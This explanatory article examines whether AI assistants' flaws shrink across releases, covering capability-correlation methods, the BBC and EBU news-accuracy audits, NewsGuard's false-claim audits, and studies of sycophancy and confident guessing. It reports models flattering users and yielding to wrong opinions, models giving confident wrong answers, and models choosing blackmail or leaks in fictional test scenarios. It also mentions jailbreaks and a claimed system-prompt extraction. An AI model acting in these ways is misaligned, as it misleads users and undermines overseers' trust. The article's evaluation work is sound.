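Some apparent changes in models come from differences in how they were tested. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that three small models reliably answered correctly, then presented the models with wrong opinions about the answers. When the opinion was given in a single round, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned its correct answer on 32.8% of the questions. All three models abandoned correct answers more often when the opinion was given over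 several rounds or as a description. Studies that test the same flaw in different ways could therefore report different rates in different years even if the model hasn't changed.

A pattern across releases can suggest a flaw's cause but doesn't prove it. A steady decline could mean that the flaw came from missing knowledge, or that the company worked on the same bad habit before every release. A reader with only one old study has no pattern to look at and needs another way to guess whether the flaw will shrink.

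### The correlation test

Comparing many models at one point in time can provide such a guess. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed the four-step method in *Safetywashing* to detect when companies and researchers present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

1. Collect the scores of many models on capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, which included school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
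2. Combine the scores into one capability score per model. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most: capability score = Σ w × z, where z is a model's rescaled score on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the scores.
3. Score the same models on the flaw, and reverse the scale where necessary so that a higher score is always better.
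4. Rank the models on both scores and calculate the Spearman correlation, which measures how similar the two rankings are.

When there are no ties, the formula for the last step is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five invented models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on avoiding invented quotations. Two models differ by one rank, so Σ d² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the second ranking were the exact reverse of the first, ρ would be −1.

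Ren and colleagues argue that a property that correlates strongly and positively with capability will probably improve as models become more capable, even if current models do badly on it. A weak correlation, which they treat as anything below 40% (a ρ of 0.4), doesn't support that prediction. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Link with capability in 2024 | Measure (higher is better) | Correlation |
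|---|---|---|
| Strong and positive | recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| | avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| | quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Weak | equal treatment in decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| | avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| | resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| Clearly negative | ethical behaviour in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
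| | avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Weak and negative correlations both fall below the 40% line, but the table separates them because they support different predictions. A correlation near zero gives no reason to expect change in either direction, whereas sycophancy's correlation of −66.8% suggests that it may get worse as models improve.

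The choice of measure can move a flaw from one part of the table to another. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. One common measure of it, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, correlated at only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score adds two things together:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

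The Brier score for answers given at one confidence level is (c − a)² + a(1 − a), where c is the model's stated confidence and a is the share of those answers that are right. Lower is better. A model that is 80% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores worse, at 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The Brier score therefore improves as models learn more, even if they are no better at judging what they know.

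### What later studies found

Ren and colleagues' 2024 results come from older models, such as Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far behind the assistants of December 2026. The links between test scores and capability can also change. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older tests of deliberately tricky text once measured something distinct from capability but no longer did so by 2024.

The distinction between what models know and how they behave has remained reasonably valid. Across the 27 models in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), factual accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a correlation of 87.3%), but honesty under pressure to lie fell (a correlation of −59.9%).

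The negative link for sycophancy is less certain. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues had found that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports only a small upward trend by release date since 2024, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.136). In *SycoPhantasy* (2026), which covers only small open models that score images, the larger models were much less sycophantic. It seems safest to expect that capability alone won't remove sycophancy, without assuming that sycophancy will grow.

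Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how much a correlation can depend on which models a study includes. Across 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. When they expanded the set to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, although the difference could be due to chance. They also measured the share of safe actions that each model correctly judged to be safe. Its correlation with general knowledge was 0.85 across the first nine models and 0.16 across 20. A correlation from fewer than about 20 models is weak evidence for any prediction.

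*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest of these tests, which covered 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly, whether positively or negatively, with capability tests than with other tests of the same property. A shared scoring format was also a better predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so at least the format problem has persisted in newer models.

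### Why a correlation may not predict the next release

A correlation across models compares products from many companies, but most users stay with one assistant and get its successor. Wang and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each of six companies with at least four models. Some were positive and others negative, and the averages were close to zero (−0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks). A pattern that holds across the industry may therefore be little help in predicting how the next version of ChatGPT will behave.

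A flaw can also be less common in more capable models because those models are newer, even if capability did nothing to reduce it. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.880 between capability and release date across 757 models. If companies have worked on a flaw year after year, newer models will have less of it and will also be more capable, so the flaw will correlate with capability. In that case, the improvement could stop when the companies turn to something else.

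Findings that link something to a general capability score may also go out of date. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores across 421 models. According to the paper, this result is equally consistent with one general ability and with several abilities that improve together. If there are several, and they start to improve at different speeds, the links may disappear.

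A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of a change. If each model made fewer errors than the next less capable one, ρ would be 1, even if error rates only fell from 40% for the least capable model to 39% for the most capable. Anyone using the test needs the scores as well as the correlation.

A ceiling effect can also hide a flaw. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave in to false pressure less often than o3 (13.0% against 18.0%). The paper attributes this to GPT-4.1 already accepting so many claims as true that pressure could hardly make it accept more. A study that measured only the effect of pressure would have made GPT-4.1 look more independent than o3.

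Most importantly, a flaw's weak correlation with general benchmark scores is no reason to expect the flaw to persist, because a company can work on it directly. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models for flattery, posing as human, encouraging dependence and similar behaviour. Grok's violation rate fell from 67.3% of checks to 13.8% in 19 months. By September 2026 its rate was lower than those of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both score higher on general benchmarks. Such a fix may have side effects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes recent studies in which training to improve one property, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.

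The correlation test is thus most useful when there is also a plausible reason why more knowledge or skill would remove the flaw. Such a reason is easy to see for common misconceptions and much harder to see for flattery.

### Five findings classified

The findings below show how the two ways of sorting work together. The last comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which gave 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions without web search and told them to answer only if confident.

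| Finding | Claim type | Likely cause | What to check now |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model is less biased than another because its accuracy on the BBQ benchmark is higher (Desai and colleagues) | current ranking | the test itself | the ranking on a bias test with another format |
| Claude Sonnet 4 presents itself as the one person who understands the user's work (Huang and colleagues) | deployed behaviour | what training rewards | the same message on the current model |
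| Models favour sponsored products (*Just Ask for a Table*) | deployed behaviour | product design and business incentives | whether the user's plan has advertising, and how it works |
| An advertising label on a product people asked for lowers their trust in the AI (Qin and colleagues, cited in *Monetizing Intelligence*) | human effect | user behaviour | whether the label still looks similar and people still notice it |
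| Models give confident wrong answers instead of admitting that they don't know (Jackson and colleagues) | error pattern | missing knowledge, and what training rewards | accuracy and willingness to guess, separately |

The BBQ finding is probably a result of how the test works, though it looks like a claim about behaviour. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, so a higher score may only show better reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other tests of bias.

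Confident wrong answers have two causes, and the figures from Jackson and colleagues make it possible to separate them. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is

share wrong = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

where the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get fully right. The rest are partly correct answers and admissions that it doesn't know. The first factor reflects missing knowledge. The second depends on the model's willingness to guess, which Jackson and colleagues, following Kalai and colleagues, attribute to tests that reward a lucky guess more than an honest "I don't know".

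GPT-5 at its high setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. It therefore answered about 0.61 × 0.81 = 49% of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but judging from its overall score, it answered only about 31% of all questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 49%. If GPT-5 had guessed as rarely as Opus, its share of wrong answers would have fallen to about 30% with no change in accuracy. Raising its accuracy to 50% without changing its hallucination rate would have reduced that share only to about 41%.

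Accuracy should rise fairly steadily as models become more capable, whereas their willingness to guess can change abruptly. On a different test, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a similar rate of 98 to 99% for GPT-4.1 and its mini version, but only 3 to 4% for the smallest GPT-5 models. Those last figures are so far from the 81% for full GPT-5 that a reader shouldn't assume a hallucination rate from one test, or one size of model, applies to another.

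## Factual errors from one release to the next

If factual errors come mainly from missing knowledge, each new model should make fewer of them. Testing this requires putting similar questions to successive versions of an assistant and grading the answers the same way each time, which few people have done. The two best-known attempts concern news, a hard case because the facts keep changing after a model's training ends.

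### The BBC's two rounds

In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. It opened its website to the assistants for the test, and BBC journalists with expertise in the topics graded the answers, according to Owen (2025). The results, published in February 2025, showed significant problems in 51% of the answers.

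The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then ran a larger round with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), they chose 30 questions that audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They collected answers in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025, using the assistants' free versions with default settings. The organisers removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions. The journalists found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader.

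The fall from 51% to 45% doesn't compare like with like, because the first figure covers one broadcaster and the second covers 22. The EBU therefore also compared the BBC's answers alone, using 362 from the first round and 237 from the second.

| BBC answers with a significant problem | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Accuracy, Gemini only | 46% | 25% |
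| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall improvement is probably real, but the improvement in accuracy may not be. A rough calculation that treats every answer as independent gives a 95% interval of 6 to 22 points for the overall fall. For accuracy, the interval runs from a rise of 1 point to a fall of 13. The true uncertainty is larger because the four assistants answered the same questions and probably had trouble with some of the same ones.

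The two rounds also differed in ways that could have made the later results better or worse. The BBC used ChatGPT Enterprise and the Pro versions of Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which may have made the later answers worse. But the broadcasters had to settle the 2025 questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned developing stories, which are the hardest for assistants.

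ChatGPT ran GPT-4o in both rounds, so its results don't test a successor, and its accuracy did not improve. The EBU doesn't identify the models behind Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini is the only one known to have had a new model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it made the largest gain in accuracy. That fits the prediction about missing knowledge, but it is a single case, and Gemini had the most room to improve.

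Other figures from the two rounds aren't directly comparable. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that 19% of the first-round answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. In the second round, the EBU found significant accuracy problems in 20% of all answers. The first figure leaves out every answer that didn't cite the BBC, and the second includes misquotations, so the similar percentages don't show that accuracy stayed the same. The figures on quotations also have different units. In the first round, 13% of quotes from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article, while in the second, 12% of answers containing quotes had a significant problem with them.

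By the time the EBU published its report in October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still relying on the 45% figure in July 2026, more than a year after the tests, and no new round of testing seems to have replaced it. The figure is now mainly evidence about GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and whichever models Copilot and Perplexity used in the spring of 2025.

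### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has repeatedly tested leading assistants since July 2024, giving each one 30 prompts about false claims in circulation. Some prompts are neutral questions, some assume that the claim is true, and some are written as if by a user who wants to spread it (NewsGuard, 2024). Analysts record whether the assistant corrected the claim, gave no real answer, or repeated the claim with little or no caution. Because some of the prompts are designed to draw out false claims, ordinary users probably meet such claims less often than the test results suggest.

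| Round | Repeated the claim | No real answer | Corrected the claim | False share of real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit, July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| January 2026 | more than 28% | not given | not given | unknown |

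The last column follows from the others: it is the number of false answers divided by the number of false and corrected answers together.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports a rise from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025 and attributes it to web search. Assistants had stopped declining to answer, and they now drew on a polluted web that included sites seeded by Russian disinformation operations. The title is correct for those two months, but August 2024 had the lowest error rate of any round in the table. The rate rose from 30% to 35% between the first audit and August 2025, and it fell between December 2024 and August 2025. From December 2024 to June 2025, the assistants gave more real answers while repeating fewer false claims. Across the table, non-answers steadily disappear, while the false share of real answers goes up and down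 without a clear direction.

Much of the change in error rates between rounds probably comes from the claims tested. NewsGuard picks new ones for each round, and in 2026 it used only ten, so a few convincing falsehoods can change the average a lot. NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that false answers and non-answers together rose from 44% to 62% between one audit and the next. Ten assistants are unlikely to have become that much worse at the same time. If NewsGuard had repeated some claims in every round, readers could tell whether the questions had become harder or the assistants had become worse.

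Perplexity corrected every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later, according to The Decoder. Gaining search can't explain that decline, because Perplexity had searched the web from the start.

Search explains some individual errors. Talbot and Olson (2025), in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, describe a June 2025 claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during Iran's war with Israel. The evidence was a screenshot from a flight-tracking site, whose own records showed no such landing. The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au carried the story, and six of 11 assistants then repeated it as fact. Assistants with search found the false story in established news outlets, one of which NewsGuard rated 100 out of 100. Without search, they would have had no information about the flight.

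NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI companies data for reducing the errors it measures. Its version labels may also be unreliable. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) lists ChatGPT-5.2 for the January round, and NewsGuard's May edition lists it again, although ChatGPT's default model that month was first GPT-5.3 Instant and then GPT-5.5 Instant. Either NewsGuard chose an older model or it didn't update the label.

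### More answers, right and wrong

An assistant that stops declining questions can become more useful and also make more errors. In the August 2024 round, the assistants gave 51 corrections, 18 false answers and 31 non-answers per 100 prompts. In the August 2025 round, they gave 65 corrections (14 more), 35 false answers (17 more) and no non-answers.

Let b be the benefit of one correction and h the harm of one false answer, and count a non-answer as zero. The change in value per 100 prompts is then

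(65b − 35h) − (51b − 18h) = 14b − 17h

This is positive only if h is less than about 0.82b. Where a wrong answer does little harm, the change is an improvement. For a false report about a war or a vaccine, h could be several times b, and users would then have been better off with the older, more cautious assistants. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes the same tradeoff without numbers, reporting that web access and fewer refusals made the assistants more useful for some prompts but also led them to spread more falsehoods.

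However, a non-answer isn't always neutral. NewsGuard (2025) also reports a broader failure rate that counts non-answers as failures, and that rate fell from 49% to 35% over the same year. The audits can therefore support the claim that assistants got much worse or the claim that they got better, depending on how much a refusal helps or harms the person asking. That depends partly on what the person finds elsewhere, since someone who gets no answer will probably keep looking.

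NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested that alternative directly. With two NewsGuard researchers, NPR wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. Assistants corrected the narratives about three quarters of the time and left them completely unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the search engines. NPR's questions differ from those in NewsGuard's regular audits, so the 75% isn't evidence of progress from the 65% of August 2025. But for someone who would otherwise use a search engine, NPR's comparison with search engines is better evidence of an assistant's net value than any error rate in the table above.

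### Developers' own figures

AI companies can run the same test on an old model and its successor on the same day, which outsiders rarely manage. The companies report the results themselves and choose which tests to publish.

Iacono reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 made about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on web-search queries resembling real ChatGPT use. The size of the absolute improvement depends on GPT-4o's error rate. If GPT-4o had made errors in 20% of its answers, GPT-5 would make them in 11%, while a starting rate of 4% would fall to 2.2%. Iacono also warns that such company comparisons may combine a new model with new prompts, tools and testing software, so they don't isolate the effect of the model.

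At almost the same time, NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, which tested ChatGPT-5, found that ChatGPT repeated false claims much more often than a year earlier. The two results are compatible because OpenAI measured errors on typical queries, while NewsGuard asked about new false claims, where much of what the search returns may be wrong. For the same reason, taking 45% off the ChatGPT error rate in the EBU's study would not reliably estimate how GPT-5 would have done there.

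OpenAI's figures don't always improve either. The company reported that o3 did worse than its predecessor o1 on questions about people, although o3 scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its own measures, the free model's errors also fell when GPT-6 Luna arrived in October 2026, then partly rebounded three weeks later. The free model in November therefore looks better when compared with August but worse when compared with early October. Knowledge doesn't normally vanish in three weeks, so the October rebound probably came from a change in how the model answers.

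### Why better models may go on guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation for confident errors that survive from one model to the next. In a passage that the EBU quotes, they argue that training and evaluation "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a small chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing.

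On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model knows 60 answers and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. On average, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong if it guesses, compared with 60 right and none wrong if it admits what it doesn't know. Guessing gives it a higher score, so a company that selects models by such scores will select for guessing.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

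p − (1 − p)c

which is above zero only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With no penalty, guessing always pays. With a penalty of 1 point, it pays only when the model is more likely right than wrong, and the cautious model in the example wins by 60 points to 40.

If the grading stays the same, the argument predicts that later models will make fewer errors as they learn more but will still never answer "I don't know". Suppose the next model has learned 80 of the 100 answers. It will guess at the other 20 and get 15 wrong, half as many as before, and those errors will sound as confident as its correct answers. A sudden fall in errors with no gain in knowledge would suggest that the company had changed what it rewards.

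The falling refusal rates fit this account. In the EBU's study, assistants declined 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the first BBC round. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation where a good journalist would have explained the limits of what was known. But refusals could also have fallen because search gave the assistants more to say, or because companies decided that refusals annoyed customers. Some models also guess far less than others of similar accuracy, as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus showed on AA-Omniscience, so frequent guessing isn't inevitable.

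The argument applies only when the model has some sign that it might be wrong. In late May 2025, more than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that he was still the pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. A reward for admitting uncertainty might not have helped, because a model trained before April 2025 had good reason to be confident. It might not have helped with the cargo plane story either, because assistants took that story from sources that looked reliable.

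### What has shrunk and what hasn't

The best-supported improvements in the BBC's series are mostly in presentation, which companies can change through instructions and product design, and have little to do with stored knowledge. Assistants became much better at separating fact from opinion and at supplying context, and answers without any direct link to a source fell from 25 to one. The evidence that plain factual errors on ordinary questions have declined consists mainly of OpenAI's own figures and Gemini's improvement. This makes a decline likely, but its size is very uncertain.

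Errors about recent or changing facts have persisted. In the EBU's study, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A newer model's training data covers more recent events, but the model still has to search for the past week's news, and the search can return an old page. Copilot relied on a 2006 article when it told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

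The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found similar errors in 2026 when it put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The chatbots generally answered correctly and avoided well-established falsehoods. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes quoted a weekly allowance for asylum seekers that the government had replaced in June 2025. Asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total up to 1 August and subtracted July's arrivals but not those of 1 August.

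Several assistants in that test also gave different answers to the same question on different days. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, they sometimes gave 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and sometimes 2022. A researcher who asks each question only once before and once after a new release could mistake this variation for an effect of the release.

AI assistants can still repeat new false claims after someone has corrected them. Full Fact (2026) reports that several models gave it misinformation about fake images and false claims both before and after it published articles on them. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six assistants on emerging news. Their accuracy varied considerably by region and dropped sharply when the prompts were imperfect.

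Sourcing has improved in some products and stayed poor in others. In the BBC's comparison, significant sourcing problems fell to between 10% and 15% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. Across all 22 broadcasters, Gemini's figure was 72%, which is why it came last overall. But Gemini did best on factual accuracy, excluding quotes. By the EBU's raw counts, journalists found significant errors in 14% of its answers and 20% of ChatGPT's. A reader who cares mainly about serious factual errors would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion from the overall scores.

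By May 2026, ChatGPT was the weakest at crediting sources in a different comparison with Claude, Gemini and Grok, described in The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The article also claims that accuracy hadn't improved in over a year, but it bases this on results from different studies. It quotes NewsGuard's 35% from August 2025, although NewsGuard had published a lower figure three months before the article appeared.

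### A lower error rate with more errors

The total number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls, because more people may be using the assistant. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's international survey.

| Among 1,000 people, per week | Before | After |
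|---|---|---|
| People who ask an assistant | 70 | 100 |
| Answers with a significant accuracy problem | 31% | 25% |
| Seriously inaccurate answers | about 22 | 25 |
| Other answers | about 48 | 75 |

The rate falls by a fifth, but the number of seriously inaccurate answers rises by about 15%. The rate would have had to fall to just under 22% to keep that number from rising.

The 30 new users previously got their news from other sources. If those sources had seriously misinformed six of them (20%), the total misinformed would have fallen from about 28 to 25, even though the assistants made more errors. If those sources had misinformed fewer than about 11% of them, the total would have risen.

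## Flattery and unsafe answers from one release to the next

More knowledge should reduce factual errors, but it may do little to reduce sycophancy, because a model can have the right answer available and still give the one the user wants to hear.

### How training raises or lowers sycophancy

When companies train assistants on people's ratings, people typically compare two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the company adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well with that second model. Suppose, as an invented example, that one answer is correct but unwelcome and the other is wrong but flattering. When raters can check the facts, 70% of them prefer the correct answer. When they can't, only 40% do. If q is the share of requests that raters can't check, the correct answer wins this share of the comparisons:

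0.7(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.7 − 0.3q

This falls below half once q exceeds two thirds, and training then rewards flattery. Making the model more capable doesn't help, because it only gets better at producing whichever answer training rewards.

Approval training is the usual explanation for sycophancy, but Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that much of the behaviour appears earlier. They tested 741 checkpoints, which are saved states of a model during its training, from 30 open models. Each test began with a short moral account, such as one by someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model had to give its verdict again. The measure of yielding is

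capitulation = P(verdict changes after disagreement) − P(verdict changes after a neutral remark)

averaged over both first verdicts. In the peanut case, disagreement raised the probability that a model called Hermes-3 would change its verdict from 0.12 to 0.94, a difference of 0.82. The subtraction is necessary because some models change their verdicts for no reason. At the end of its first training stage, OLMo-3 7B did so with an average probability of 0.46 after a neutral remark.

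Most of the models already gave way to users before post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when the developers added texts containing instructions. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low until post-training began, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Post-training could also lower it. The median size of the change over post-training, whether up or down, was 0.11. Of two assistants built on the same OLMo base model, the ordinary version gave way less than the base, and the version trained to reason at length gave way more.

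Huang and Cai also found that the questions on which a model gave in to pressure depended heavily on its own post-training. They tried to predict these questions for the released Tülu-3 8B, after accounting for how it behaved without pressure. Results from its own preference-training checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while results from a sibling model built on the same base removed only 19%. Two releases with the same average score may therefore fail on quite different questions, and a successor's score on the questions its predecessor failed is weak evidence of how it would do on the rest.

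None of the 30 models is a leading commercial assistant, because the method needs access to checkpoints that most companies keep private. Giving in was sometimes harmless or even useful, since the models might have been right to change half of their first verdicts.

### Three generations of Gemini

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compared eight variants of Google's Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 on 350 prompts that invited sycophancy, for example by stating a false premise, claiming expertise or demanding praise. Each variant answered the prompts with no added instruction, with a short instruction to put truth before agreement, and with a longer one prescribing a series of reasoning steps. Another Gemini model scored the 8,830 responses from 1 to 5, where higher is worse.

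| Mean sycophancy score | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variants, all conditions | 1.43 | 1.83 | 1.48 |
| All variants, no added instruction | 1.90 | 2.64 | 2.01 |
| Flash only, all conditions | 1.43 | 1.71 | 1.53 |
| Flash only, demands for praise, no added instruction | 2.77 | 3.66 | 2.64 |

Sycophancy rose with Gemini 2.5 and fell again with 3.0. The first two rows aren't fully comparable, because Gemini 2.0 had no large "Pro" variant, but the smaller Flash model shows the same pattern on its own. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, capability rose from 62.1% to 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while the sycophancy score barely changed, from 1.43 to 1.42. Someone who knew only the results for 2.0 and 2.5 would probably have expected 3.0 to be even more sycophantic.

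The short instruction had a larger effect than any change of generation. It lowered the mean sycophancy score by 1.05 points, from 2.21 to 1.16, whereas the largest change between generations without an instruction was 0.74. On demands for praise, it lowered the mean from 3.27 to 1.28, about 88% of the possible reduction on a scale that starts at 1. The longer instruction worked less well, with a mean of 1.42.

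A model's configuration can thus matter more than its version. The instruction was only five sentences long, but every prompt in the audit invited sycophancy, so the audit can't show whether it also made the models contradict users who were right.

The scoring has several weaknesses. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the eight tested models and received the lowest score. A check with DeepSeek V3 as a second judge found no sign of favouritism. In the batch that covered all three generations, Gemini was about half a point stricter than DeepSeek on each. The human check is less reassuring because the five raters included Keough and three relatives, and the raters agreed poorly on how sycophantic an answer was. Keough acknowledges that the published confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow, because the same prompts recur across models and conditions. Widening the interval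 around the 0.74-point rise by that factor gives roughly 0.5 to 1.0, so the rise still looks real.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known increase in sycophancy lasted only a few days. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began replacing it with an earlier version on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

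OpenAI's first explanation, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This fits the account of approval training. A person may like being told to quit their job and regret quitting a month later, but only the first reaction is available as feedback soon after the conversation.

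The system instruction may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the instruction before and after the withdrawal and found changes that could explain the flattery. If the claim is correct, a researcher who tested the updated model through the API, without that instruction, would have seen less of the problem than ChatGPT's users did. The remedies OpenAI listed included changes to training and system prompts.

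Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune that the company's published specification for its models already had a section against sycophancy. A written policy is evidence of a company's intentions, but this one was a poor guide to what OpenAI released.

According to Willison, OpenAI had made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since its launch. Researchers who tested "GPT-4o" on 26 April could therefore have reached very different conclusions about flattery from those who tested it in mid-May.

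### Newer models under longer pressure

Some evidence suggests that models became less agreeable after 2023. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) presented three models with 353 opinions about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. In English, GPT-4o mini agreed with 18% of the opinions, Gemini 1.5 Flash with 11% and Claude 3.5 Haiku with 3%. The researchers conclude that these models were much less sycophantic than GPT-3.5 and other models of its time, which often agreed in an earlier study by Nehring and colleagues. But the new prompts attributed each opinion to a friend of the user and offered "neutral" as a possible answer. Both make it easier not to agree, so the wording may explain part of the apparent improvement.

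Even for these three models, the English figures don't hold in every language. When the researchers translated the prompts into Arabic, agreement rose to 45% for GPT-4o mini, 36% for Gemini and 21% for Claude.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested newer models under much heavier pressure. A language model played a user who was confidently mistaken about a fact or took a stereotype for granted. It answered each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. Another model judged when the assistant had given in completely.

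| Share of cases in which the model gave way | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
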